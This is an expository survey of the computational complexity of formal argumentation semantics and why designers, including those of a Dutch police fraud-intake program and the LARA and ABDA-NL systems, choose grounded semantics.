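One test question asked whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's esophagus. A news headline described a burn, but the body of the same report attributed the injury to vomiting. A scoring model gave the body text 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the body text attacked the headline. The grounded extension included the body text and a published correction but not the headline, and the language model correctly answered no. Given the same five passages without scores or acceptance marks, the language model had answered yes. If the scores had been reversed, the headline would have attacked the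 body text.

For most questions, the semantics had no evidence to remove. With ten retrieved passages per question, the grounded extension contained all the evidence for 73% of the questions in the CONFACT dataset, 82% in AVeriTeC and 93.5% in DeepFact-Bench. Arguments in an extension cannot attack each other, so the graphs for those questions had no attacks.

Han and colleagues also varied what the language model received on CONFACT:

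| Information added to the evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Credibility scores and acceptance marks | 80.33% |
| Credibility scores only | 78.52% |
| Neither | 78.23% |
| Acceptance marks only | 76.72% |

The marks improved accuracy only when the model was also given the scores they were based on. The final model also receives the rejected passages, so the grounded extension serves as advice and doesn't limit which passages the model can use.

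### Mutual attacks, hidden arguments and uncertainty

An agent that has no ranking could use resolution-based grounded semantics, which tries both ways of settling each mutual attack. It deletes one attack from each mutually attacking pair and computes the grounded extension of the resulting graph. It repeats this for every combination of deletions and keeps the smallest extensions by inclusion. For the care agent it returns {a, d} and {b, d}, so the agent skeptically accepts d, as it would under preferred semantics.

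Baroni, Dunne and Giacomin report in *Computational Properties of Resolution-based Grounded Semantics* that this semantics fully meets a set of general requirements that earlier proposals met only in part. However, acceptance is harder to decide than under ordinary grounded semantics, since credulous acceptance is NP-complete and skeptical acceptance is coNP-complete. Checking a proposed extension still takes polynomial time. In the framework that encodes a propositional formula, deleting one attack from each pair x ⇄ ¬x chooses a truth value for x, so some extension contains the argument Φ exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Computing the grounded extension for one set of deletions is fast, but n mutual attacks allow 2ⁿ such sets.

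An agent deciding what to say faces a similar search. Suppose a debate already contains the clauses and Φ, and a speaker who privately holds the literal arguments wants grounded semantics to accept Φ. If she puts forward x without ¬x, x has no attacker and enters the grounded extension in the first round. If she puts forward both, they remain undecided and defeat no clause. She therefore succeeds exactly when her choice of literals satisfies the formula. Choosing what to say is NP-hard, even though judging the finished debate takes polynomial time. If the opponent can also answer with hidden arguments, the speaker needs a choice that no reply can defeat, which is the form of a Σ2P problem.

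Probabilities turn the search into a counting problem. In one common kind of probabilistic framework, each argument is present with some probability, independently of the others. Take the formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z). Let x, y and z each be present with probability 1/2, and let the clauses and Φ always be present. The agent accepts Φ if the arguments present satisfy both clauses. This happens in the four outcomes with y and in the one with x and z but not y. These are five of the eight equally likely outcomes, so the agent accepts Φ with probability 5/8.

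This graph has no cycles, so the probability is the same under every admissibility-based semantics. For a larger formula of this kind, the probability is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. Even when the formula contains no negation, counting these assignments is complete for #P, the class of problems where the task is to count the certificates of an NP problem. Computing the exact probability of grounded acceptance is therefore #P-hard. An agent can estimate the probability by drawing random graphs and evaluating each one. If the graphs contain cycles, grounded semantics keeps an advantage for this estimate because each sample can be evaluated quickly.

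### Acceptance conditions and preferences

Abstract dialectical frameworks replace attacks with a more general relation. Each statement has an acceptance condition, a logical formula about the statements that link to it. Strass and Wallner's *Analyzing the Computational Complexity of Abstract Dialectical Frameworks via Approximation Fixpoint Theory* gives the example of going for a swim if there is no rain or if it is hot. A plain framework is the special case in which every condition requires that no attacker is accepted.

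The grounded procedure still works in rounds and starts with every statement undecided. In its more precise version, each round marks a statement true if its formula holds however the undecided statements turn out, and false if the formula fails in all those cases. There are still at most n rounds for n statements, but testing whether a formula always holds is coNP-complete. Strass and Wallner show that checking a proposed grounded result is DP-complete, which means it combines an NP question with a coNP question. Most other problems also move up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. The increase is largest for naive semantics, where skeptical acceptance needs only logarithmic space in plain frameworks but becomes Π2P-complete here.

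The increase mostly disappears if every link is an attack or a support and the designer records which. To check whether a statement could still turn out false, the agent sets its undecided supporters to false and its undecided attackers to true, then evaluates the statement's formula once. Strass and Wallner found that these bipolar frameworks have the same complexity as plain ones, except for skeptical acceptance under naive semantics. The applications they knew of produced bipolar frameworks.

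Preferences can cause a more basic failure, in which no grounded extension exists. Assumption-based argumentation uses rules to derive conclusions from assumptions, and a set of assumptions attacks another assumption if the set derives its contrary. A variant called ABA+ adds preferences among assumptions and reverses an attack when the target is preferred to one of the attacking assumptions. This preserves the conflict, unlike in a value-based framework.

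Dimopoulos, Dvořák and colleagues, in *Redefining ABA+ Semantics via Abstract Set-to-Set Attacks*, give the example of Alice, who wants to travel to Tokyo (t), stay for two weeks (w) and sleep in a five-star hotel (h). She cannot afford all three, so w and h together attack t. She would rather have a short trip than none, so she prefers t to w, which reverses the attack, and t attacks the pair {w, h} instead. Nothing attacks t, w or h individually, so every set defends all three, and a complete extension would have to include them all. But t attacks {w, h}, so a set containing all three is not conflict-free. The framework therefore has no complete extension, and so no grounded one. Other ABA+ frameworks have two grounded extensions.

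The order of costs also reverses. "Repaired grounded" in the table is the replacement that Dimopoulos and colleagues propose.

| Semantics in ABA+ | Credulous acceptance | Skeptical acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Grounded | in Σ3P | Π2P-complete |
| Repaired grounded | in Δ2P | in Δ2P |
| Preferred | Σ2P-complete | in Π3P |

Σ3P and Π3P form the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, and Δ2P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time with repeated calls to an NP solver. Stable semantics now has the lowest complexity in the table, partly because an ABA+ agent can still easily check that a set attacks everything outside it but has no known quick way to check whether a set defends an assumption.

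The repair keeps the usual test for admissible sets but sets a stricter condition for when a set must include an assumption. If an attack targets several assumptions jointly, the agent need not accept any of them until it has countered the attack or rejected the others. For Alice, this gives the single grounded extension {t}, so she goes to Tokyo, but the length of the stay and the hotel remain open. The repaired extension always exists and is unique, but the known method for finding it still relies on an NP solver.

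### The cost of building the arguments

The running times in the complexity table grow with the number of arguments, and structured systems can produce very many arguments from a few rules. ASPIC+, a widely used system of this type, builds arguments by chaining rules together. Suppose a conclusion is 20 steps away from a fact, and two different rules can supply each step. These 40 rules form 2²⁰ chains to the conclusion, just over a million, and each chain is a separate argument. Grounded semantics takes polynomial time in the size of the argument graph, but here that size grows exponentially with the number of rules.

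Variables can enlarge the input even earlier. A rule with five variables has 100⁵, or ten billion, specific versions if there are 100 objects to fill them. *Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog* (Diller, Gaggl and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that avoids generating most of these versions. ("Grounding" here means replacing variables with constants and is unrelated to grounded semantics.) The program translates the rules into Datalog, a database query language, and uses a query engine to find the replacements that the rules can use. It also leaves out rules that cannot affect the result.

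For some systems an agent need not build the arguments at all. In assumption-based argumentation without preferences or variables, it can run each grounded round on the assumptions:

1. Derive everything that follows from the assumptions accepted so far.
2. Set aside every assumption whose contrary appears among the results.
3. Derive everything that follows from the assumptions that remain.
4. Accept each assumption whose contrary does not appear in step 3.

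An assumption passes step 4 exactly when the accepted set defends it, because every set that could attack it contains something set aside in step 2. All four steps run in time polynomial in the number of rules and assumptions, however many arguments the rules could generate.

### Infinite frameworks

A few rules can even generate infinitely many arguments. Given the fact p and the rules "if p then q" and "if q then p", ASPIC+ can build an argument for p, one for q from p, another for p from that q, and so on without end. Andrews and San Mauro study infinite frameworks in which a program can determine whether any given argument attacks another. In such frameworks the grounded procedure may not finish even after infinitely many rounds. Suppose z has infinitely many attackers y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, and the accepted set first attacks yₙ after round n. After any finite number of rounds, the accepted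 set has not yet attacked all of z's attackers, so z enters only in the first round after all the finite ones.

Andrews and San Mauro show that grounded acceptance in these frameworks is Π¹₁-complete. A Π¹₁ problem, the infinite counterpart of a coNP problem, is to decide whether something holds for every set of numbers, including infinite sets. Grounded acceptance has this form because an argument is in the grounded extension exactly when it belongs to every set whose members are precisely the arguments that the set defends. Skeptical acceptance under stable semantics is also Π¹₁-complete, so grounded semantics loses the advantage it has in finite frameworks.

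Much of the difficulty comes from arguments like z that have infinitely many attackers. In a computably finitary framework, each argument has finitely many attackers and a program can list them. Every argument in the grounded extension then enters after finitely many rounds. The table compares the three settings, using results that Andrews and San Mauro collect or prove.

| Problem | Finite | Infinite, computable | Computably finitary |
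|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, credulous | in P | computable | computable |
| Grounded | P-complete | Π¹₁-complete | Σ⁰₁-complete |
| Stable, skeptical | coNP-complete | Π¹₁-complete | Σ⁰₁-complete |
| Stable, credulous | NP-complete | Σ¹₁-complete | Π⁰₁-complete |

Σ¹₁ is the infinite counterpart of NP. For a Σ⁰₁ problem, such as whether a computer program ever halts, a program can confirm every "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no". For a Π⁰₁ problem, the reverse is true. A grounded agent can therefore confirm that it should accept an argument, but it may never learn that it should not. An agent that uses stable semantics credulously can confirm rejections but not always acceptances. Neither problem is easier than the other, so grounded semantics loses the computational advantage it has in finite frameworks.

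Xu and Luo (2026) proved in *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* that even deciding whether a grounded agent accepts anything at all is Σ⁰₁-complete in computably finitary frameworks. The grounded extension is non-empty exactly when some argument has no attackers, so the agent must search an infinite list of arguments for one. In their proof, argument number s has a self-attacking attacker unless a given computer program has halted within s steps. An argument without attackers therefore exists exactly when the program halts. For preferred semantics, Xu and Luo place credulous acceptance at Π⁰₁, the same level as for stable semantics. They show that skeptical acceptance is no harder than Π¹₁ but leave its exact level open.

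## The case for choosing a semantics by its cost

On plain finite frameworks, grounded semantics is much easier to compute in the worst case than preferred, stable or semi-stable semantics. One reason to consider this difference when choosing a semantics is that the computation may not finish, which affects what the agent does. A designer might object that one should first settle which arguments the agent ought to accept and then find the fastest way to compute them.

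Suppose the care agent uses preferred semantics with the skeptical rule and has one minute to decide. Its graph is usually small enough for the solver to finish in time. One day the graph has 300 arguments and the solver runs out of time. The agent must still decide what to do about the message to the family, so it applies a fallback rule, perhaps "say nothing". Its actual standard is then "preferred semantics if the solver finishes, otherwise the fallback". Whether the solver finishes depends on the processor, the solver's version and the shape of the graph, so two copies of the agent with the same arguments could act differently.

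Under grounded semantics, an engineer can calculate the longest running time in advance. Each round takes two passes over the attacks, one to mark every argument that the accepted set attacks and one to find the arguments whose attackers are all marked. With 300 arguments there are at most 90,000 attacks and 300 rounds, so the agent needs at most 54 million steps, which would take an ordinary computer about a second. The engineer can put that limit in a safety assessment. For preferred semantics, the engineer would mostly have to rely on running times from test graphs.

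An auditor can also recheck a grounded verdict by running the procedure again. Some verdicts under computationally harder semantics are just as easy to check. For example, if the agent credulously accepts an argument under preferred semantics, it can publish an admissible set that contains the argument. Skeptical verdicts are harder to check, because no known short certificate always proves that every preferred extension contains a given argument, and even checking a proposed counterexample is coNP-complete. The auditor must therefore repeat the search or trust the solver.

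### Expressiveness and tractability

This line of argument is older than Dung's model. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, considered a knowledge base, a store of sentences that a larger system queries. If the sentences can use all of first-order logic, no program can always determine whether a given sentence follows from them. Without quantifiers such as "all" and "some", the problem is coNP-complete.

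A mathematician with an open problem may be willing to wait months for an answer, but a robot that needs to know whether it is raining before it can act may get stuck on a minor subgoal. Levesque and Brachman concluded that a general-purpose service must be dependable in both its correctness and the resources it uses. They did not think good average speed was enough, because nobody could say what an average query looked like.

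They considered three remedies and called all of them "pseudo-solutions":

- Faster theorem provers help, but they guarantee nothing.
- A time limit guarantees a reply, if only "unknown". But what the system concludes then depends on the power of one particular program, and nobody can give a simple account of the logic it follows. The designer gets an answer, "but not the one we wanted".
- A restricted language limits what the knowledge base can leave open. A database of university courses cannot record that a course belongs to either mathematics or history without saying which, so a program can answer questions by looking up and counting entries.

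Levesque and Brachman favored the third remedy because the system still computes exactly what its sentences imply. They also showed that removing one operator from a simple language can make a reasoning problem much easier. The operator narrows a term such as "friend" to "male friend", so the full language can describe a person whose male friends are all doctors. The smaller language can still describe a person whose friends are all doctors. In the smaller language, a program can decide in quadratic time whether one description covers everything that another describes, a problem that is coNP-hard in the full language.

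The argument carries over to semantics only in part. The counterpart of a restricted language is a restricted graph, such as one without cycles, where all the semantics based on complete extensions agree. Grounded semantics allows any graph and changes which answer counts as correct. In that respect it resembles the time limit, but its definition mentions only arguments and attacks, so the result does not depend on the machine. Levesque and Brachman wanted a similar service for logic, one between simple retrieval and full inference whose definition did not depend on how any program worked. They found it hard to design.

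In their view, different languages take different positions on the tradeoff, and none is better overall, not even the most tractable one. They also noticed that the best formal accounts made reasoning with defaults harder than reasoning without them, which is odd because falling back on a default seems like a natural way to save effort.

### Well-founded semantics and defeasible logic

Logic programming later offered a choice much like the one between grounded and stable semantics. For example, a logic program may consist of the two rules "p if not q" and "q if not p". Under stable model semantics, this program has two models, one in which only p is true and one in which only q is true. Well-founded semantics gives a single model that may leave statements undefined, and here it leaves both p and q undefined.

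Dung translated an argumentation framework into a logic program with two general rules: an argument is acceptable if it is not defeated, and it is defeated if an acceptable argument attacks it. He proved that the stable models of this program correspond to the framework's stable extensions, and that the program's well-founded model corresponds to the grounded extension.

One way to compute a well-founded model is to alternate between a low estimate of what is true and a high estimate of what might be true. In the Ralph's Sunday example, x attacks y and y attacks z. The first high estimate includes every argument as possibly acceptable, and y and z as possibly defeated. Nothing can defeat x, so x is acceptable and y is defeated. The next high estimate excludes y from the acceptable arguments. Nothing can then defeat z, so z is acceptable too. The grounded procedure also accepts x first and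 then z.

In *Transformation-Based Bottom-Up Computation of the Well-Founded Model*, Brass, Dix and colleagues predicted around 2000 that many designers of deductive databases, which combine stored data with rules, would choose well-founded semantics. Their first reason was that it has a unique model. Their second was that computing this model takes time polynomial in the amount of stored data, whereas deciding whether a program has any stable model is NP-complete even without variables. Much of their work went into speeding up this computation, since the standard alternating procedure can take quadratic time on programs for which they expected linear time to be enough.

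Speed was more central to the case for defeasible logic, a family of rule systems in which contrary evidence can block a conclusion. In 2001, Maher's *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* proved that a program can compute all the conclusions of a theory without variables in time proportional to the theory's size. Skeptical reasoning in default logic, by contrast, is coNP-hard even with very simple rules. Maher recommended defeasible logic for very large sets of rules, and wrote that the more expressive languages had produced no practical applications in nonmonotonic reasoning. *Efficient defeasible reasoning systems*, by Maher, Rock and colleagues, made a similar complaint and reported programs that could handle hundreds of thousands of rules. These researchers were promoting an alternative, but their work shows that some designers did choose a formalism for its speed.

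Defeasible logic is cautious about conflicts between rules. Suppose one rule is that birds typically fly and another is that animals with broken wings typically do not. For a bird with a broken wing, neither conclusion follows in defeasible logic, while default logic allows either rule to be applied. If the designer gives the second rule priority, it follows in defeasible logic that the bird does not fly.

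Rules that support the same conclusion can also defeat opposing rules together. In Maher's example, a platypus is a monotreme and has fur, which suggest that it is a mammal, but it lays eggs and has a bill, which suggest that it is not. If the monotreme rule outranks the egg rule and the fur rule outranks the bill rule, it follows in the logic that a platypus is a mammal, although no single rule outranks both opposing rules. A formalism that takes little computation can therefore settle many conflicts if someone supplies the priorities.

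### LARA

*Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) gives computational tractability as one reason for using grounded semantics. The paper describes LARA, a language in which researchers or AI research agents write out their claims with the evidence, inference steps and known objections. A program called a checker tests whether each argument is complete, builds an argumentation framework and computes its grounded extension.

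In the main example, an experiment suggests that a new method improves accuracy on a certain kind of data. The research record also includes a failed experiment, in which the improvement disappeared when the data changed. LARA's rules for this case require evidence that the effect holds on other data. The first version of the program lacks that evidence, so it has no complete argument for the claim. The second version adds the evidence, which completes the argument, but it also declares the failed experiment as an attack, which defeats it. A separate claim, that a score of 0.71 is lower than one of 0.74, is undefeated in both versions.

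The checker gives each claim one of four statuses:

| Status | Condition |
|---|---|
| Justified | The grounded extension contains an argument for the claim |
| Contested | It contains none, but at least one argument for the claim is undecided |
| Defeated | Arguments for the claim exist, and accepted arguments attack all of them |
| Gap | No complete argument for the claim exists |

In the example, the claim about accuracy moves from "gap" to "defeated". Readers can also tell a deadlock from a claim that nobody has supported, which they couldn't do from a list of accepted arguments alone. If the care agent's four arguments each supported a separate claim, the checker would report all four claims as contested.

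He and Liu give three reasons for choosing grounded semantics. Its extension is unique, so the report is deterministic. Computing the extension takes polynomial time. Grounded semantics is also skeptical, accepting an argument only if the argument has a defense against every attacker. Each report identifies the exact files and rules behind it, and anyone can rerun the check in milliseconds. The checker and a separate reference version produced identical reports on all 673 test inputs.

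However, a polynomial-time method can still require a lot of computation. The reference version looks up at most n³(n + 1) possible attacks to evaluate n arguments, or 101 million for 100 arguments. He and Liu also construct programs for which the number of lookups does grow with the fourth power of n. But this is a limit of that method, and the two-pass method described above needs at most 2n³ steps.

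They acknowledge that a report can be deterministic under other semantics too. The checker could call a claim justified if every extension contains some argument for it, defeated if every extension attacks all the arguments for it, and contested otherwise. It would need a further status for frameworks without extensions. For the care agent under preferred semantics, the message to the family would be justified, withholding treatment would be defeated, and the two treatments would remain contested. This report is as repeatable as the grounded one and more informative, so the uniqueness of the grounded extension does not by itself settle the choice.

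The drawback is the amount of computation required. He and Liu prove that credulous acceptance under complete semantics remains NP-complete even for frameworks that come from valid LARA programs, so LARA's restrictions do not remove the difficulty. In the satisfiability framework, each preferred extension either contains Φ or attacks it, so a checker that examined all preferred extensions would report Φ as defeated exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. Anyone who rechecked that report would have to establish again that no such assignment exists. Under grounded semantics, the report would list Φ as "contested" whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

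### Objections to judging by the worst case

Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, argued against Levesque and Brachman's recommendation. They pointed out that the worst case may be rare. NIKL, a system that sorted concepts by their definitions, could take exponential time if every concept had a full definition. In practice, many concepts had none, and the system responded quickly. A polynomial bound also does not ensure that an agent will meet its deadline, because some task will always need a faster answer than the system can guarantee.

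Their other objections concern how a restriction affects the system's users. If the language cannot express what users need, they build something outside it and do the computationally demanding reasoning there, in a form that differs from one application to the next. A care agent that uses grounded semantics could have the same problem. It leaves both treatments undecided, so someone has to write extra code to pick one, and the semantics gives no rule for that choice. A published ranking of values or rules at least lets people see how the tie is broken.

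Doyle and Patil also thought that banning a computationally demanding construct outright was often unnecessary. People understand nested clauses, but only to three or four levels, and a representation language could set similar limits. For argumentation, a designer could keep preferred semantics and limit the treewidth of the graphs.

Doyle and Patil mainly proposed judging a system by its expected utility, which counts the value of its answers as well as the time they take. Suppose a preferred answer is worth 10 to the care agent's users, a grounded answer 6 and a timeout 0. Preferred semantics is then better if fewer than 40% of decisions time out. If a timeout can injure a patient and counts as −1,000, the limit falls to about 0.4%. Levesque and Brachman's strict standard therefore makes sense where delay is disastrous and the designer cannot show that it is very rare. Doyle and Patil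 accepted that such applications exist but considered them unusual.

The agent could also compute the grounded extension first and return it whenever the preferred computation runs out of time. A timeout is then worth 6, and preferred semantics scores higher on this measure even if timeouts are common. The two answers cannot conflict, because every preferred extension contains the grounded one. But how much the agent accepts would again depend on the speed of its machine, which is a problem for an auditor who has to reproduce its decisions.

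### When preferred semantics looked cheaper

Designers can also be wrong about which semantics is easy to compute. In the 1990s, researchers extended admissible and preferred sets to default logic and other formalisms whose standard semantics used stable extensions. In 1999, Dimopoulos, Nebel and Toni reported in *Preferred Arguments are Harder to Compute than Stable Extensions* that the field had "tacitly assumed" the newer semantics would make reasoning easier.

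The assumption had a good intuition behind it. An agent looking for a stable extension that contains x must settle every argument in the framework, while an agent looking for an admissible set that contains x needs only x and the arguments that defend it. Suppose x has no attackers and shares a framework with the statements of Bert, Ernie and Elmo, which attack one another in a circle. The agent can establish that {x} is admissible without looking at the other three statements. Under stable semantics, the framework has no extension because of that circle, even though the circle is unrelated to x.

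The worst-case results did not bear the intuition out:

| Formalism and task | Stable | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Logic programs, credulous | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Logic programs, skeptical | coNP-complete | Π2P-complete |
| Default logic, credulous | Σ2P-complete | Σ2P-complete |
| Default logic, skeptical | Π2P-complete | Π3P-complete |

Preferred semantics is no easier for credulous reasoning and one level harder for skeptical reasoning, as in plain frameworks. The entries for default logic are higher because deriving a conclusion there already involves a coNP-complete problem.

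Dimopoulos and colleagues accepted that the local search is often easier in practice. They also thought the extra computation needed for skeptical reasoning would not matter for the intended applications, such as legal argument, where one side puts forward a case and defends it against every objection. A designer who compares semantics by how much computation they need therefore has to know which task the agent will perform. Concern about computation also does not always favor a cautious semantics, since people hoped that preferred semantics, which Dung calls credulous, would be easier to compute.

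### Polynomial semantics between grounded and preferred

A designer who insists on polynomial time has options besides grounded semantics. Nieves, Osorio and Cortés, in *Studying the grounded semantics by using a suitable codification*, propose three alternatives that also run in polynomial time. Each accepts every argument that grounded semantics accepts, and sometimes more, but everything it accepts belongs to every preferred extension. Nieves and colleagues obtain these semantics by translating the framework into a logic program about which arguments are defeated and adding inference rules to the procedure for well-founded semantics.

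One added rule allows reasoning by cases, and the example given for it has the same graph as the care agent. If a is accepted, it defeats c. If a is rejected, b has lost its only attacker, so b defeats c. The agent can therefore reject c, withholding treatment, without deciding between a and b. Grounded semantics leaves c undecided because it does not combine the two cases.

Under another rule, the agent rejects an argument if assuming that it stands leads to its defeat. Suppose u attacks itself and v, while v and w attack each other. Under grounded semantics, the agent accepts nothing. With this rule, it rejects u. It then rejects v, because only u could defend v against u, and accepts w. The only preferred extension is also {w}. The third semantics uses both rules.

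These alternatives also produce odd results. In the care agent's case, reasoning by cases rejects c but leaves d undecided, even though c is the only attacker of d. No complete labelling allows that combination. The agent would conclude that it should not withhold treatment, but would have no accepted argument for telling the family that treatment is under way.

Naive semantics takes less computation than any of these, but it ignores which argument attacks which. A limit on computing time can rule out preferred semantics for a particular agent, but it leaves the designer with several candidates. The designer needs a further reason to choose grounded semantics, such as its caution or simple definition.

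## The case that caution and uniqueness, not cost, explain the choice

The Netherlands Police uses grounded semantics in a program that handles complaints about online trade fraud, such as fake web shops and sellers who never deliver. The developers' stated reasons for choosing it do not include speed. *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024) sets two requirements for decision support in law enforcement. Experts must be able to understand and correct the program's advice, and the program must be able to abstain, because a wrong decision has serious consequences. Odekerken calls the second requirement cautiousness and meets it by choosing grounded semantics.

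### The fraud-intake program

The police receive tens of thousands of these complaints a year. People using the old web form often left out facts that determine whether a case is fraud, so analysts had to contact them later. The new program looks for facts in the text of a complaint, lets the person correct them, and asks questions until no further answer could change its advice. It may advise accepting the complaint, rejecting it, treating it as a civil case or consulting a human expert.

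The program has 43 rules, which its developers wrote with experts from the police and the public prosecution service. In a simplified version of one rule, someone is usually a victim of fraud if they paid, received nothing after a long enough wait and did not deal with a trusted web shop. The program can ask about 15 facts, with questions such as "Did you pay?" It chains the rules into arguments in a version of ASPIC+. No argument can attack a reported fact, but two arguments attack each other if their rules lead to contradictory conclusions.

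In one of Odekerken's examples, John has paid a web shop for a bicycle, received a tracking code and waited three days. One argument is that he will probably receive nothing, and a second extends it to the conclusion that he is a victim of fraud. A police officer objects that the postal company is on strike, so something will eventually arrive. The officer's argument and the first argument attack each other, and the officer's argument also attacks the argument for fraud. Grounded semantics leaves all three undecided. Preferred semantics gives two extensions, one of which contains the argument for fraud, so an agent that used the credulous rule would accept that John is a victim.

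An agent using preferred semantics with the skeptical rule would also abstain here, because the other extension contains only the officer's argument. The need for caution therefore rules out credulous acceptance but does not by itself require grounded semantics.

Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025) add uniqueness as a reason in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, writing that criminal investigation calls for "a single-status semantics with a strong sceptical flavour". With only one extension, the program can give each claim a single status: defended, out, blocked or unsatisfiable. These correspond to "justified", "defeated", "contested" and "gap" in LARA's reports, so "unsatisfiable" means no argument for the claim exists.

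People have used the program more than 300,000 times since September 2019. Analysts, who typically decide independently of its advice, agree with it on about 85% of submitted complaints. That agreement rate depends on the rules and fact extraction as well as the semantics, so it is weak evidence that grounded semantics was the right choice.

### Stability and relevance

The program can stop asking questions about a claim once the claim is stable, meaning that its status would remain the same whatever further facts the person reported. (This use of "stable" is unrelated to stable semantics.) A question is relevant if some set of answers would make the claim stable, but the same set without the answer to that question would not.

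For example, suppose a shop's web address resembles that of a popular shop. One rule leads from this resemblance to the conclusion that the address is a misspelling of the popular shop's, and another leads from the misspelling to deception. Nothing attacks the resulting argument, so the claim of deception is accepted under grounded semantics. But if the shop is found to be registered with a trustmark company, a third rule leads to the conclusion that there is no deception. The two arguments then attack each other, and the claim becomes blocked. The claim was therefore not stable before the registration was known, and the question about the trustmark was relevant.

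Deciding stability and relevance is hard even under grounded semantics. Odekerken and colleagues prove that the first problem is coNP-complete and the second is Σ2P-complete. Each of the 15 facts may be true, false or unreported, so there are 3¹⁵ (about 14.3 million) combinations. Some facts exclude others, which reduces the number to 5,443,200. The program can compute a claim's status for any one combination in polynomial time, but it cannot check millions of them between questions.

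The difficulty comes from the missing facts. In the earlier formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y), the person can report whether x and y are true. Each literal has a rule leading to each clause it satisfies, and one more rule leads from the two clauses together to Φ. The program can build an argument for Φ exactly when the reported facts satisfy the formula. Before the person reports anything, the status "unsatisfiable" is therefore stable for Φ exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. The same construction works for any formula. No argument in it attacks another, so the problem is equally hard under every semantics in this report, including naive semantics.

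Grounded semantics also loses its advantage over stable semantics here. Suppose some arguments in a plain graph may turn out to be absent, and the agent wants to know whether it will skeptically accept a given argument whichever of them are present. Under stable semantics, a counterexample is one possible version of the graph and a stable extension of it that omits the argument. Such a counterexample is quick to check, so the problem is in coNP, as it is under grounded semantics. The problem is Π2P-complete under preferred semantics, so grounded semantics keeps an advantage over preferred semantics.

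The team did care about running time, but they reduced it without changing the semantics. Because stability is computationally hard to decide, *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Borg and Bex) approximates it in polynomial time. The approximation never wrongly reports that a claim is stable, but it can miss a stable claim, so the team accepted that the program may ask an unnecessary question.

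Odekerken and colleagues later solved both problems exactly with answer-set programming. They tested their method on 351 cases, each combining the police rules with a randomly chosen set of reported facts.

| Task on the police rules | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of all claims | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Relevance of one question | 0.17 s | 4.8 s |
| Relevance of one question, with support for priorities among rules | 0.35 s | 13.6 s |

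They consider these times low enough for online use. In the same cases, the approximation gave the wrong stability status for 69 of 1,689 claims. Despite its polynomial bound, it was also slower on very large artificial rule sets. With 5,000 literals, it took 82 seconds on average, while the exact method took one second.

Relevance remained difficult to compute on larger inputs. With a limit of ten minutes, the exact method solved all 75 artificial cases with 90 literals but only 16 of the 75 with 140 literals. Finding every relevant question also takes noticeably longer than testing one, especially early in a conversation, when the program has few facts. The program on the police website uses fast heuristics for both tasks, because the exact methods did not exist when the team built it in 2018 and 2019. Its stability check takes 1.7 milliseconds on average.

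This history is the best evidence against a purely computational explanation. The developers wanted a cautious program, and they looked for better algorithms when the questions they needed to answer turned out to be hard. But they chose grounded semantics before they had those algorithms, and its polynomial acceptance test may still have made it attractive.

### Explaining a verdict as a discussion

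Designers may also choose grounded semantics because they can present its verdicts as a conversation. Bowers, Caminada and colleagues (2026), in *ABDA-NL*, describe a program that does this with the Grounded Discussion Game. A proponent defends an argument against an opponent, and the game has four moves:

- The proponent states that an argument *has to be* the case.
- The opponent answers that an attacker of that argument *can be* the case.
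- The opponent *concedes* an argument after retracting all its attackers.
- The opponent *retracts* an attacker after conceding an argument that attacks it.

The proponent wins if the opponent concedes the main argument. If an argument comes up twice, the discussion ends and the opponent wins. The proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the main argument is in the grounded extension.

In Ralph's case, the proponent starts with "Ralph goes fishing". The opponent replies that he may be visiting his parents, and the proponent answers that they have to be away. Nothing attacks this answer, so the opponent concedes it, retracts the argument about the visit and concedes that Ralph goes fishing. For the care agent, the proponent starts with treatment A and the opponent raises treatment B. Only treatment A can answer treatment B, so the proponent has to repeat it and loses for doing so. This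 is why an argument's defense of itself does not count under grounded semantics.

ABDA-NL's largest built-in example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a lawsuit over the ownership of a baseball, which has 77 arguments and 24 attacks. A user can open the objections to any conclusion, read the replies, and suspend an assumption to see which conclusions change. The program recomputes everything in milliseconds. A language model answers questions about the case and translates new rules from English, but it does not determine which arguments the program accepts.

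However, ease of explanation is closely related to computational complexity. A short discussion that a reader can check quickly is a certificate, and skeptical verdicts under preferred semantics often lack one. A designer who chooses grounded semantics because its verdicts are easy to explain therefore benefits from its low complexity, perhaps without thinking about speed.

### Experiments on human judgment

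If grounded semantics matched how people reason, that would be another reason to use it. *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) summarizes two earlier experiments that suggest it does not. In 2010, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues gave people everyday arguments arranged in two simple graphs. All standard semantics give the same result on one graph. The other has the same structure as the care agent's four arguments, and there preferred semantics, which accepts d, predicted people's answers better than grounded semantics did.

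Cramer and Guillaume's own 2018 experiment added a third graph of five arguments, three of which formed a cycle of attacks. Both preferred semantics and CF2 semantics again predicted the answers better than grounded semantics. CF2 divides a graph into clusters in which every argument can reach every other along the attacks. It applies naive semantics to one cluster at a time, starting with those that no other cluster attacks, and removes the arguments that its earlier choices attack.

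The 2019 experiment used twelve graphs of three to eight arguments, with 60 arguments in total. The 61 undergraduate participants imagined looking for treasure on an island where some inhabitants lie. For example, one islander might say that another is untrustworthy and that there is treasure behind the bridge. Each participant saw six of the graphs, both as text and as drawings, and marked every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. They then discussed the arguments in small groups and gave a final individual answer.

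For each semantics, the prediction was "accept" if every extension contained the argument, "reject" if every extension attacked it, and "undecided" otherwise. The table shows how often the predictions matched the final answers.

| Semantics | All 61 participants | 49 coherent participants | 27 coherent participants who departed from grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 74.97% | 82.79% | 73.09% |
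| CF2 | 75.46% | 82.24% | 79.75% |
| Preferred | 68.42% | 75.17% | 73.70% |
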